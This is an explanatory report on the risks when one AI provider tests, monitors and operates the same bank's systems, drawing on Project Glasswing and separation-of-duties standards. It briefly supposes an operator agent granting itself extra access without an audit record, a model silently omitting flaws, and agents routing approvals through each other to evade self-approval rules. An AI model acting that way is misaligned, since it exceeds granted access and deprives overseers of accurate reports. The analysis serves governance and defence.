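# When one AI provider tests, monitors and runs the same customer's systems

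## The three jobs and the customers who give them to one provider

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google develop large language models, which are programs that are trained on enormous amounts of text and can read documents, answer questions and write code. An agent is a model that also takes actions, such as running commands, querying a database or filling in a form. Banks and other organisations now give agents three jobs that different people, and often different firms, used to do. The tester searches the organisation's software for security flaws (vulnerability discovery). The monitor checks that staff, clients and systems follow the law and internal rules (compliance monitoring). The operator does the daily work, such as matching a bank's record of its trades against other firms' records of the same trades (core operations). A customer that gets all three from one AI company,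 its provider, depends on that company for both the work and the checks on it.

The jobs differ in what they need.

| Job | Data it reads | Permissions it holds | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | Source code, system settings, a running copy of the software | To run programs and attack a test copy; sometimes to propose changes to the code | Reports of flaws, demonstration attacks, suggested repairs |
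| Monitor | Identity documents, transactions, activity logs, the rules themselves | To read widely, raise alerts and hold up a case | Alerts, clearances, a record for auditors |
| Operator | Ledgers, confirmations from trading partners, bank statements, client files | To prepare or make entries in business systems | Matched accounts, completed files |

Failures are also easier to notice in some jobs than in others. If the operator enters a wrong settlement amount, somebody's ledger will probably fail to balance. When a tester misses a flaw, its list of flaws is shorter, and when a monitor misses a breach, it sends no alert. In both cases the customer sees what it would see if the flaw or breach didn't exist. The customer can judge an operator largely by results, but it has to take much of the tester's and the monitor's work on trust.

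### Goldman Sachs

Goldman Sachs has brought one provider into all three areas, though the public evidence is much better for some than for others. In American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding*, Marco Argenti, the bank's chief information officer, said its developers first used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, inside Devin, a programming agent from another company, Cognition. A developer sets the specification, the regulatory limits and the intended result. The agent then writes and tests the code, and humans review it.

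This gave the bank enough confidence to try Claude on operations. Engineers from Goldman and Anthropic spent time with the bank's specialists in trade accounting and client onboarding, watching how they used their computers and looking for bottlenecks. The agents they built read documents, pick out the people and companies in them, and work out whether the bank needs to ask for anything more. For instance, if a client and the client's spouse both own part of a company, the agent has to recognise that the bank must run a separate check on the co-owners.

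Ordinary software already handles most such cases. Argenti wanted a model for the exceptions, such as an identity card about to expire or a record with a small discrepancy. At a bank with hundreds of millions of transactions a day, even one case in a hundred adds up to a lot of exceptions.

Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told American Banker that the accounting system and the compliance platform remain the authoritative records, while Claude extracts and compares information and people make the final decisions. Goldman also does not let AI decide trades, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting.

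The evidence for the operator's job is good, because a named executive described it on the record. The evidence for the monitor's job is only partial. The agent vets the bank's clients, which banks call "know your customer" or KYC, and this is a narrow part of compliance. Argenti does not describe the agent checking the bank's other agents.

The tester's job is the least certain. Testing can mean checking whether new code works or attacking it to find a way in, and the evidence for the second kind comes from anonymous sources. Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) reports that these sources told reporters in April 2026 that Goldman, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were testing Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. US officials had urged the banks to run it against their own systems. The banks declined to comment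 or had no immediate response.

None of these accounts mentions a single contract or model that covers all three jobs at Goldman. Mythos and the Claude model behind the accounting agents are related, but the bank may well use them under separate terms. Goldman has also invested alongside Anthropic in a joint venture.

JPMorgan Chase is a stronger example on the security side. It was the only bank Anthropic publicly named at the start of its testing programme. *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei shared a stage for the first time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists it with Goldman, Citi, the insurer AIG and Visa among the firms where Anthropic has put Claude into production. The list does not show which tasks Claude performs at each firm.

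### Project Glasswing

The testing programme is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026 when it unveiled the model Mythos Preview. Anthropic kept the model off general sale because a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, and it did not think that it or anyone else had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. About 50 organisations, including JPMorgan, Amazon and Apple, got early access so that they could search their own code first.

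Anthropic published the first results on 22 May in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries and protects a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. At an unnamed partner bank, Mythos Preview also helped staff stop a fraudulent $1.5 million wire transfer after an intruder took over a customer's email account. Detecting fraud is part of monitoring, so the bank was already using a model brought in for testing to do a second job.

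Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. The model estimated that they contained 23,019 flaws, 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, then checked 1,752 of the serious ones. They judged 90.6% to be real and confirmed 62.4% as high or critical, which is a respectable record for a search on this scale. But these percentages measure only false alarms, and a customer who relies on a single tester most needs to know how many flaws the model missed.

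In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. By then many partners were also using Mythos Preview to write fixes and check new code before release, so the model that looks for flaws in their code has also written some of it.

Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic's open-source scanning added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these have so far been rated high or critical. The figures come from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times larger.

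On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a broader scheme, described in its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Vetted security teams apply for one of three tiers. The Defense tier covers work such as responding to break-ins. The Red Team tier adds authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems. The Specialized tier has the fewest restrictions and is for a small group that tests safety-critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier. Anthropic has since replaced the model too, and *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) covers the November version.

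Finding flaws has proved much easier than removing them. Two days after the merger, Anthropic (2026) introduced a wider security effort called the Cyber Mission and acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet brought "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Outsiders have been harsher. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, reports that Anthropic's public ledger of findings in open-source software held 37,966 entries on 2 November. Of these, 217 were marked as fixed, 419 as withdrawn and more than 1,600 as duplicates. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received from Anthropic's newer scanning service, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine.

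EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports a tally from Anthropic with a higher repair rate: 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, with 629 confirmed as patched. The two sets of numbers evidently count different things. The ledger's total of 37,966 continues a series that began in May at 23,019, which was the model's own estimate before most of the human checking, so dividing the 217 fixes by that total makes the repair rate look worse than it is. On either count, maintainers have fixed only a small minority of the vulnerabilities.

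This is weak evidence of what a bank gains from the same model. Open-source maintainers are short of time, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. But companies can repair their own code without waiting for anyone. Users of Anthropic's commercial scanning product patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complains that Anthropic withholds details and asks for trust, and says that Mythos is not better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He gives no measurements for the second claim, and there was contrary evidence at the time. Anthropic cited the UK's AI Security Institute, which had found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks.

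The complaint about secrecy has more force. Anthropic has partly answered it by publishing a hash of each open-source finding, as its *About this dashboard* explains. A hash is a short fingerprint that does not reveal the text. Once the disclosure window closes, Anthropic publishes the text, and anyone can check that it matches the hash. This shows that nobody rewrote the finding after the hash was published, but it does not show that the flaw is real. The partners' much larger totals come from a survey.

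### One catalogue for all three jobs

A customer can end up with the same provider everywhere without an invitation to Glasswing. Anthropic sells Claude Code for programming and Claude Security, which scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs. In May 2026 it added about ten ready-made agents for finance. Lichtenberg reports that their tasks include KYC checks, audits of financial statements, insurance claims and the month-end close, when a firm settles its accounts for the month. The customer adapts each agent to its own policies and approval chains, and can run it alongside its staff or have Anthropic operate the infrastructure.

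The finance agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7 at launch, and in the same month Claude Security customers were using the same model to patch their code. A firm that bought both products in May 2026 could therefore have had one model searching its software for flaws, vetting its clients and closing its books, without any special arrangement. No customer has publicly described doing exactly this.

The October scheme allows a similar overlap. Anthropic's generally available models block most security work, and the new tiers relax those blocks for approved teams. Each tier covers Mythos and two models that other customers use for ordinary business, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. An approved bank can therefore test its systems with a model it also uses to run them.

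Outside finance, the named examples cover fewer of the three jobs. Cloudflare and Mozilla have publicly used Claude as a tester, but Anthropic's account of their work does not cover compliance or daily operations. The commercial incentive still extends beyond one industry or provider. Lichtenberg describes contracts with banks, law firms, healthcare systems and government agencies as central to the business of both OpenAI and Anthropic, partly because a model built deep into a customer's work is costly to replace. Anthropic predicted in June that many rivals would have models with Mythos-level hacking skills within six to twelve months, which would let them offer testing on similar terms.

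### How far firms already rely on outside AI

The best figures on adoption come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey of its kind, run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator. Third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms rated "high-materiality", meaning the ones that matter most to them. The figure was 35% in 2024, according to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). Third parties supplied 39% of all AI systems, up from 17% in 2022. Operations and IT accounted for about 31% of systems and no other area for more than 11%, so the most activity is in the operator's job.

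Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of third-party AI, compared with 77% for AI they had built in-house, and 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts. Most of these firms therefore already rely on what a supplier tells them about its product, even before anyone asks the supplier's model to check something else.

Agents are widely deployed but rarely given much autonomy, so with most of them a person can still catch errors before they take effect. According to 凤凰网, 80% of respondents had deployed agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year.

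The survey relies on self-reports from about 100 firms. It counts any outside supplier as a "third party", so the 53% figure treats a bank with five AI vendors the same as a bank with one. The survey therefore shows how much firms depend on outside AI, but not how often one provider does all three jobs.

### Four degrees of overlap

"The same provider" can describe quite different arrangements, and the risks depend on which of them a customer has.

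The loosest link between the tester and the operator is that they come from the same company. They have the same shareholders and sales team, even if the products have little else in common.

The overlap is closer when the models doing these jobs belong to the same family. Mythos Preview and Claude Opus are separate models with different abilities, but the same developer trained both. If the unnamed sources are right about Mythos, Goldman's overlap is at least this close.

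In a still closer arrangement, the same model does two or more jobs in separate sessions, each with its own instructions and data. The unnamed bank that used Mythos Preview against wire fraud is an example if it also used the model on its own code, which was the purpose of its membership. Any customer that bought both Claude Security and the finance agents in May would be another.

The overlap is tightest when the same running agent does the work and checks it, using shared credentials (the passwords and digital keys that prove what software is allowed to do). The agent has one memory and one set of permissions, so an attacker who tricks it has tricked both the operator and its monitor. None of the customers above has described such a set-up for all three jobs, but a small version of it is common advice. The safeguards Bandyopadhyay recommended to banks included human review, checks against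 the ledger, and having the model cross-check its own output before presenting it.

These distinctions matter because two separate things can go wrong. First, a company that sells the operator may have a reason to go easy on it when it also sells the tester and the monitor. This concern arises whenever one company sells all three, even if they are different models. Second, the tester and the monitor may overlook the mistakes the operator makes. That could happen even if everyone acts in good faith, and it depends on how much the models have in common, whoever sells them.

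## What separation of duties requires

A long-standing rule in accounting splits the handling of money into four duties. One person authorises a transaction and another records it. A third has custody of the asset, such as cash, stock or the power to send a payment. A fourth reconciles the records by comparing them with outside evidence such as a bank statement. Small firms can't always spare four people, so they at least try not to give one person two duties when one could be used to hide misuse of the other.

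A fake-supplier fraud shows what the rule prevents. Suppose one clerk handles every step of paying suppliers. The clerk adds an invented cleaning company to the supplier list with a bank account the clerk controls, enters an invoice for £9,000, approves it and sends the money. At the end of the month, the clerk compares the bank statement with the ledger and correctly reports that they agree, so nothing looks wrong.

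If the firm splits the duties, the clerk can still invent the supplier and enter the invoice, but a manager has to approve the payment and may ask who ordered the cleaning. To get the money out, the clerk needs an accomplice, and approaching a colleague is risky because the colleague might report it.

The split also catches honest mistakes. If the clerk types £9,000 for an invoice of £900, a manager who looks at the original invoice can see the error. Catching mistakes depends on the manager looking at the evidence afresh, while deterring fraud depends on the manager having separate motives from the clerk. A customer who puts AI agents in these roles needs to know which of these benefits it still has.

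### The formal versions

In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed separation of duties, under the name "separation of privilege", as one of eight design principles for secure computers. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because the owner can give the keys to "distinct programs, organizations, or individuals", and then no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Bank safe-deposit boxes work this way, and so do nuclear weapons that fire only when two people give the correct command.

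Another of the eight principles, least common mechanism, is to minimise mechanisms that many users share and all depend on. A mistake in such a mechanism can harm every user, and the mechanism has to satisfy all of them. A model that tests, monitors and operates the same bank is a very large shared mechanism. But Saltzer and Schroeder cautioned that their principles work best as warnings, not absolute rules. When a design breaks one, the designer should check for problems and either deal with them or show that they don't matter.

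David Clark and David Wilson brought the accounting rule into computer security in 1987. They argued that businesses care more about keeping their records correct than about keeping them secret. In their model, staff can change the ledger only by running approved procedures that keep the books consistent, and the system lists who may run which procedure on which data. Someone must certify each procedure before it is used, and that person may not run it. Clark and Wilson accepted that two employees could still conspire, and suggested pairing them at random so that a would-be thief couldn't count on working with a friend.

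Real systems don't always fit the model. Nash and Poland examined a widely used commercial product that protected financial transactions. Its policy was sensible and included separation of duty, yet the product failed both Clark and Wilson's rules and the US government's security criteria of the time. They also described a dynamic rule, in which a person's permissions depend on what that person has already done. Under such a rule, an employee might be allowed to enter some payments and approve others, but never both for the same payment.

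*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the catalogue of controls that American federal agencies use. Its control AC-5 requires an organisation to identify the duties that need separating and set up access to its systems accordingly. The accompanying guidance recommends dividing functions among "different individuals or roles". A related NIST standard, reproduced in CSF Tools' *Separation of Duties*, gives programming, quality assurance and assessments as examples of functions to divide.

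Banks apply the same idea to whole departments through the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors maintains. The first line is the business, which takes risks and manages them. The second line, mainly risk management and compliance, monitors and challenges the first. The third line, internal audit, examines the other two and answers to the board, not to the managers it audits. The institute's 2020 revision lets firms blend first-line and second-line roles, but internal audit has to stay independent of management. The operator's job belongs to the first line and the monitor's to the second. The tester can work for any of the three, depending on who commissions the test.

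Software engineers have the most detailed test of independence. IEEE 1012, a standard last revised by IEEE (2025), covers verification and validation, which means checking that a system meets its requirements and does what its users need. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) explains that the standard treats this work as independent only if the organisation doing it is independent of the developer in three ways. Technical independence means that the checkers did not build the system and that they form their own understanding of it. Managerial independence means that they choose what to examine and can report on it without the developer's permission. Financial independence means that someone other than the developer controls their budget, so the developer can't end an awkward test by cutting its funding. The US National Academies sum this up as freedom to work without interference or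 restraint, and call independence the most misunderstood feature of such checking.

### Which jobs can share a provider

None of these rules gives a verdict on AI providers. The table applies their reasoning to each pair of jobs.

| Test | Operator and monitor | Operator and tester | Tester and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting rule | Conflict: one party records transactions and reconciles them | Conflict if the tester can change live records | No conflict |
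| Two keys (Saltzer and Schroeder) | Conflict if a payment needs the monitor's clearance | Conflict if new software needs the tester's approval | Conflict only if one action needs both approvals |
| Clark and Wilson | Conflict if the monitor certifies procedures that the operator runs | Conflict if the tester certifies procedures that the operator runs | No conflict, because neither runs the procedures |
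| AC-5 (NIST) | Needs separate roles and access | Needs separate roles and access | Needs separate roles if one keeps the other's logs |
| Three lines | Conflict where the bank relies on the second line to challenge the first | Conflict if the bank counts the test as independent assurance | Conflict if the tester works for internal audit |
| IEEE 1012 | Conflict if the monitor verifies the provider's own operator | Conflict if the test covers the provider's own product | Conflict only if one verifies the other |

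The operator and the monitor are the worst pair of roles to combine. If the monitor checks the operator's transactions, the provider is checking its own work, and a customer should not accept that as its only check. One provider can fill both roles when the monitor checks something else. For example, according to the bank's public account, Goldman's client-vetting agent checks clients and not the bank's other agents, so using the same provider's model for trade accounting doesn't by itself violate separation of duties.

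An operator and a tester can share a provider under stricter conditions. Someone outside the provider should decide what the tester attacks, and the tester should work on a copy of the system and be unable to change live records. The customer also needs evidence from another source before it releases the software. These conditions matter most when the provider's model has written some of the code under test, as it had for many Project Glasswing partners by June 2026.

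The tester and the monitor are the easiest pair to combine, since both only check the underlying work. But a security test looks like an attack, so it also shows whether the bank's monitoring raises an alarm. If one provider supplies both the tester and the monitor, it may configure the monitor to ignore the tester's activity, and the test then won't show whether the alarms work. The bank's own staff should decide whether the monitor gets advance notice of a test.

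A customer that gives all three jobs to one provider has to meet all of these conditions at once. Its own staff or another outside firm must then set the scope, hold the second key and supply the other evidence.

### Permissions, findings and logs

Splitting the three jobs achieves little if one of the agents can switch off a check or remove the evidence. Changing permissions, closing findings and editing logs therefore need separate owners.

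Permissions come first because they determine what every agent can do. Suppose an operator agent hits an access error during a task, grants itself wider access, finishes the task and leaves the new permission in place. Nobody intended any harm, but the bank now has an agent with more power than anyone approved. If the agent also controls the audit settings, there may be no record of the change. In its guidance to AC-5, NIST says that the people who administer access should not also administer audit. Its related rule on least privilege, which limits access to what a task needs, covers "processes acting on behalf of users" as well as users, so it applies to agents as written. When an agent asks for more access, a member of the customer's staff should decide whether to grant it.

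Wrongly closing a finding can do as much damage as missing a flaw, because the customer discards correct information it already had. NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) offers a useful precedent. When the agency's independent checkers raise an issue with a project's software, they track it until it is closed. Either the project or the checkers can close an issue, but the checkers keep following it in both cases. They give the two most serious grades of issue an extra internal review before sending them to the project. They also check proposed corrections for new hazards and for effects on their earlier results.

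An AI provider's model can find a flaw, write a repair, test it and mark the finding as closed within a few minutes. Each step may be sound, but they all depend on the same model's judgement. At a minimum, someone other than the author of the repair should rerun the attack that demonstrated the flaw. The attack either works or doesn't, so nobody has to rely on the model's own assessment. However, this check is narrow, because a slightly different attack might still succeed.

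Logs need the strictest rule. In Clark and Wilson's model, every procedure writes to a log that users can add to but not alter. A control in an older edition of NIST's catalogue, reproduced in Tenable's *Dual Authorization*, requires two authorised people to approve moving or deleting the audit records that an organisation designates. No agent should be able to edit or delete the record of its own actions or another agent's. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that a clever attacker can undo records of tampering stored inside the computer. If the provider runs the agents on its own infrastructure, much of the record of their actions starts out on the provider's machines, so the customer needs its own copy, made as events happen rather than on request after something has gone wrong.

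### Two accounts, one model

A customer could follow all of this advice and still have a serious problem, because the rules assume that different parties are different people or organisations, with their own knowledge and their own reasons to be careful. NIST expects organisations to enforce AC-5 through account management, access controls and identity checks. These can establish that two accounts are different, but not that the accounts are used by parties with separate judgement.

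The glossary in Saltzer and Schroeder defines a "principal" as whatever receives authorisations in a computer system, and therefore as the unit of accountability. An account is a reasonable stand-in for a person when the staff are human, but this does not work for agents, because a firm can open a thousand accounts for one model in an afternoon.

A bank might use one agent to prepare payments and another to approve them, with separate accounts and permissions but the same model running both. If an email that seems to come from a supplier gives new bank details, the first agent may treat it as genuine and prepare a payment. The second agent, reading the same email and the same supplier file, may make the same judgment and approve the payment. The log would show two decisions from two accounts, and the bank would have followed the wording of AC-5. A careful human approver might have phoned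 the supplier on the number already on file.

The separate accounts are still worth having. A thief who steals the first agent's credentials can't approve a payment with them, and a software fault that makes the first agent send the wrong amount may not affect the second. But Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted the second key to protect against deception, and separate accounts give much less protection against that. An email that fools one copy of a model has a good chance of fooling another copy that reads the same evidence.

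Clark and Wilson's random pairing deters theft because the thief might be paired with an honest colleague. Pairing copies of one model at random also loses this deterrent, because every copy is paired with the same model. Dynamic rules like those Nash and Poland discussed have the same problem. A bank can ensure that no agent approves a payment it prepared, but if every agent runs on the same model, the rule separates the sessions without making their judgements independent.

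Ghanem extends the point from accounts to companies. Two firms can meet the standard's conditions of technical, managerial and financial independence and still license the same model, so they could share its blind spots. A bank that hires an outside security firm may therefore get less independence than it pays for if the firm's testers rely on the model that also runs the bank's operations. Ghanem concludes that independence has to be measured for each pair of roles, because it is a statistical property that an organisation chart doesn't show.

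NIST already has a stricter definition of independence, though for a different purpose. One of its controls calls for redundant and independent filters to inspect data that crosses between systems with different security levels. Filters are independent if they have different code bases and different supporting libraries. NIST's example is a pair of image filters that use JPEG libraries from different vendors. Two copies of one model would plainly fail this test, even with separate accounts and instructions. The definition covers only those filters, but a customer could apply it to agents.

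Agents can also approve one another's requests. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) cites Microsoft guidance that recommends several agents where work crosses a compliance boundary, such as at a financial firm where one agent prepares transactions and another validates them. The paper also cites an industry analysis, which warns that agents can get round the rule against approving your own request by routing requests through each other. If the preparing agent can choose which agent to ask, and that agent is instructed to be helpful, the approval may be a very weak check.

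If one employee writes the instructions for both the preparing agent and the approving agent, that employee can still pay a fake supplier without an accomplice, and the log will show a proper second approval. A firm can guard against this by counting approvals by the person responsible for each agent rather than by the account that approved the payment.

### How much independence agent builders document

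Builders describe what their agents can do much more fully than how anyone checks them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) reviewed 63 public documents about agents: 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. A single coder recorded whether each document showed each of a range of safeguards clearly, partly or not at all.

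One of the safeguards was an independent validator, which checks the agent's work. It counted as clearly present only if the document contained evidence that the validator was separate from the component that acted, or that it used a meaningfully different source of evidence. Calling the same model a second time did not automatically qualify.

Only four of the 63 documents met the requirement that the checker be independent of the agent. Another 36 showed partial independence, 20 were unclear, two showed no independence, and the requirement did not apply to the remaining one. By comparison, 40 documents clearly described the tools the agents used, and 37 clearly described logs or other traces of what the agents did. Many documents mentioned tests, reviewers or judges, but they mostly did not explain how the checker was separate from the agent.

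The review is good evidence about public documentation but weak evidence about deployed systems. A company may have independent checks that it doesn't publish, and a research paper on another subject may leave them out. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with plenty of technical detail, so the sample isn't representative, and they decline to estimate how common any safeguard is. They also didn't report a second coder's results. Another reader might well move some documents between "partial" and "unclear", but probably not enough to close the gap between four and 40.

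Shi and DiFranzo's most useful proposal for a customer is that builders publish who or what checks the work, which evidence the checker receives, how that evidence differs from what the agent used, and what happens when the check fails. The evidence is easy to neglect. A different model may rely on the same incomplete record, and a human reviewer may see only the agent's own summary. In the case of the supplier's email, a second model from another company would have read the same email.

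### Is a tool a party?

A reasonable objection is that separation of duties is a rule for people, who can steal and be blamed, while a model is a tool. Nobody thinks a clerk and an auditor break the rule because they both use Excel. Software firms have also long compiled their code and checked it for bugs with tools from the same company, such as Microsoft, which supplies a code analyser with its C++ compiler.

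The IEEE (2004) standard for independent verification partly supports the objection. Under it, the independent team should normally use its own tools, but it may share compilers and similar utilities with the developer. The team must first test any shared tool for errors that could hide faults in the software being checked. So sharing a tool is acceptable if the team can find its errors.

Customers can usually check a compiler maker's analyser because it applies fixed rules. The same code and settings produce the same warnings, and a customer can plant a known bug to see whether the analyser reports it. The compiler's maker generally did not write the customer's code and loses nothing if the analyser finds faults in it. Ghanem argues that such deterministic tools provide real independence from a language model for the faults they cover. However, they won't detect a payment limit that is wrong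 for the business or a rule that gives the wrong person access. Much the same applies when an AI agent runs such an analyser and passes on its full output, whoever sells the agent.

The comparison is much weaker when the model has to judge whether code is safe. Nobody can list the rules a language model uses to do this, and small changes can alter its answer. In one experiment that Ghanem cites, trivial renaming reversed GPT-4's verdict on whether code was vulnerable in about one case in six. Current models find far more flaws than GPT-4, but a customer still can't inspect their rules as it can an analyser's. Planting known bugs is still worthwhile, but the results are weaker evidence of whether the model will find bugs that nobody thought to plant.

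The comparison with a compiler maker's analyser fails altogether if the model also wrote the code, because the provider's product is then checking its own work, which such an analyser seldom does. It also fails if the model can approve the code, because the model then holds one of the keys. Saltzer and Schroeder expressly allowed programs to hold keys, so a program can be a party to separation of duties even though nobody can prosecute it.

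Whether a model is a tool or a party depends on how the bank uses it. If a compliance officer reads a client's documents and uses the model to find the relevant pages, the officer is making the decision. If the officer sees only the model's summaries and approves several hundred a day, the model is in effect making the decision.

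## How the provider's commercial interests could bias its findings

When a model in effect decides whether code is safe or a client is honest, its provider's commercial interests could bias the answer, even though the model itself has no financial stake in it. The provider wants to sell more, and its employees choose what the product searches for, which results it shows and how it ranks them.

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants lists five threats to a checker's judgement in its current international code of ethics (IESBA, 2025): self-interest, self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation. The code, which sets independence standards for audits and other assurance work, doesn't bind AI companies, but an AI company that checks its customers' systems can face all five threats.

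### The five threats

Acowtancy's *Threats to Ethical Behaviour*, a guide for accountancy students, defines a self-interest threat as the danger that a financial or other interest will improperly influence someone's judgement. Suppose a bank uses a provider's coding agent to write a payments service and the same provider's tester to attack it before launch. The tester finds eight serious flaws a month before the agent's contract is due for renewal. If the provider reports all eight, the bank may decide that the agent isn't worth the money, so the provider has a reason to find or report fewer. It would gladly report every flaw in code written by a rival's agent, because providers advertise their testers by the number of flaws they find.

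A self-review threat arises when people have to rely on an earlier judgement that they or their colleagues made, and so don't examine it properly. This can happen even when no money is at stake. For example, the tester might report in March that the payments service always checks who is asking before it releases funds. In June the provider then sets up the monitor on that assumption, with no alerts for those checks. When an odd payment appears in September, the provider's staff can explain it only if they are willing to consider that the March report was wrong.

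Advocacy means promoting a client's position so strongly that objectivity suffers. A provider might help a bank write a paper assuring the banking supervisor that the bank's AI agents are safe. If the provider's monitoring later shows those agents approving incomplete client files, reporting this would mean contradicting the paper it helped write.

Familiarity comes from a long or close relationship. Anthropic's engineers sat with Goldman's accounting and onboarding specialists to learn how they worked. That is a sensible way to build an agent but poor preparation for monitoring one, because an engineer who has spent six months with a team will more readily believe its explanation that a strange log entry is harmless.

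Intimidation is pressure that deters a checker from being objective. For example, an executive might threaten to move the bank's business elsewhere if the tester keeps rating Friday's release as unsafe. The code covers pressure on the accountant, but with AI the customer can come under pressure too. A bank that depends on one provider for a scarce model may hesitate to challenge that provider's work.

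### Why silence matters most

A customer can check a reported vulnerability by running the demonstration attack, but it has no such attack to run for a vulnerability the provider left out.

Suppose the payments service contains 50 serious flaws and the tester finds 30 of them. An honest provider reports all 30, and the bank reruns the attacks and confirms every one. A dishonest provider leaves out the five most embarrassing flaws and reports 25, and the bank confirms all 25. Precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, is 100% in both cases. Recall, the share of existing flaws that the provider reports, falls from 60% to 50%. The bank can't calculate recall because it doesn't know that the service contains 50 flaws.

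A biased provider would have little to gain by inventing flaws, because the attacks meant to exploit them would fail and the customer would notice. Bias is much more likely to affect matters of judgement, where honest people could disagree.

A provider could bias its findings by underrating the severity of flaws. Many firms repair critical flaws within days and moderate ones within months, so a lower rating can postpone a repair without hiding anything. Severity is also easy to disagree about. The outside firms that checked Mythos Preview's open-source findings accepted many flaws as real but considered them less serious than the model had. Since the model rated other people's code too harshly, noticeably gentler ratings from the same provider on code that its own agent wrote would be a reason for concern.

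A provider's commercial interests could also affect the scope of its tests and when it reports the results. It could recommend a thorough attack on a bank's old mainframe but leave out the permissions of the provider's own agents. Everything in the resulting report might still be true. After confirming a flaw in its own product, the provider could wait to tell the customer until it has a repair ready or the customer has renewed its contract. Short delays are often legitimate, because an early, mistaken warning can misdirect defenders, so a self-serving delay is hard to recognise.

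A dishonest human auditor has to shade reports one at a time. An AI provider could affect thousands of customers by changing one setting, such as how confident the model must be before the product displays a finding. Nobody would need to lie. False alarms waste engineers' time, so a product manager can always give a good reason for a higher threshold, and the manager may not notice that the change also makes the company's own code look cleaner. (A model could also leave out flaws for reasons of its own, without any decision by the company.)

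### Investments, share sales and access

Anthropic and Goldman Sachs have several business ties. Their joint venture with Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman will bring Claude into the main operations of mid-sized companies. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) promises that Anthropic engineers will help build these systems and support customers over the long term, but gives no investment figures. Lichtenberg puts Goldman's contribution at $150 million and those of the other three founders at roughly $300 million each. The $1.5 billion total comes from the Wall Street Journal, and Anthropic has not confirmed it.

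The $150 million is small for Goldman, at about 0.004% of the roughly $3.7 trillion of assets under supervision that Goldman Sachs (2026) reported. Some of the money may not be the bank's own, since its head of asset management called the venture an investment opportunity "for our clients".

Goldman Sachs has other interests in Anthropic's success. It says one of its growth-equity funds was among the significant investors in Anthropic's 2025 funding round. PYMNTS's *Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs Land Anthropic IPO* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had picked those two banks to lead its initial public offering, with JPMorgan also involved. By the public filing in October, twenty other banks were working with them, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post by a former Goldman employee.

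These ties give Anthropic some reason to keep Goldman happy, but they probably affect Goldman's incentives more. A bank selling a company's shares would find it awkward to announce that the company's agents had corrupted the bank's ledgers. Customers normally have every reason to complain about a bad supplier, and those complaints are one of the main things that keep suppliers honest. Goldman's technology staff may never think about the share sale, and large banks put barriers between departments to prevent such conflicts of interest. Still, three of the banks best placed to judge Anthropic's products also stand to earn fees from its share sale.

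The joint venture also changes what Anthropic sells. It puts the company in direct competition with the largest consulting firms, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture*. Designing a client's systems and then checking them caused a lot of trouble in accounting. A customer who wants an outside check might turn to a big audit firm, but Anthropic names Deloitte and PwC among the partners that install Claude for large companies, so those firms would be checking a product that their colleagues are paid to install.

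Controlling access to restricted models gives a provider a different kind of influence. In April 2026, *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* (Sims, Azhar and Bautzer) reported that the chief executives of Goldman and Morgan Stanley had confirmed having Mythos Preview, which is firmer evidence than the anonymous accounts from the same month. Senior European banking and regulatory sources knew of no European institution with access. Some banks without access asked whether JPMorgan had gained an unfair advantage, and expected to raise this with the US Treasury.

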